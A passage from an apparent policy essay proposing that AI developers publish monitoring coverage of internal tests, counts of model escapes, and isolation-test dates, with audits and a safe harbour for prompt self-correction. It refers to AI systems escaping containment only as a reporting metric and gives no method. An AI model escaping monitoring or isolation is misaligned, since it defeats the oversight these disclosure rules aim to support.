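A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring every large developer to publish the share of internal tests it monitored, the number of escapes under a common definition and the date of its last isolation test. Readers could then compare Brannoch's 188 unmonitored tests with its competitors' numbers. The outside auditors that Illinois will require could also check these figures if the law included them in the audit's scope.

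Lawmakers could also protect firms that correct themselves. US securities law shields many company forecasts from private lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings. A similar rule could prevent plaintiffs from using a developer's prompt public correction as evidence against that developer, but still let them prove the underlying failure from other records. The rule should not protect a developer that published a statement it knew was false.
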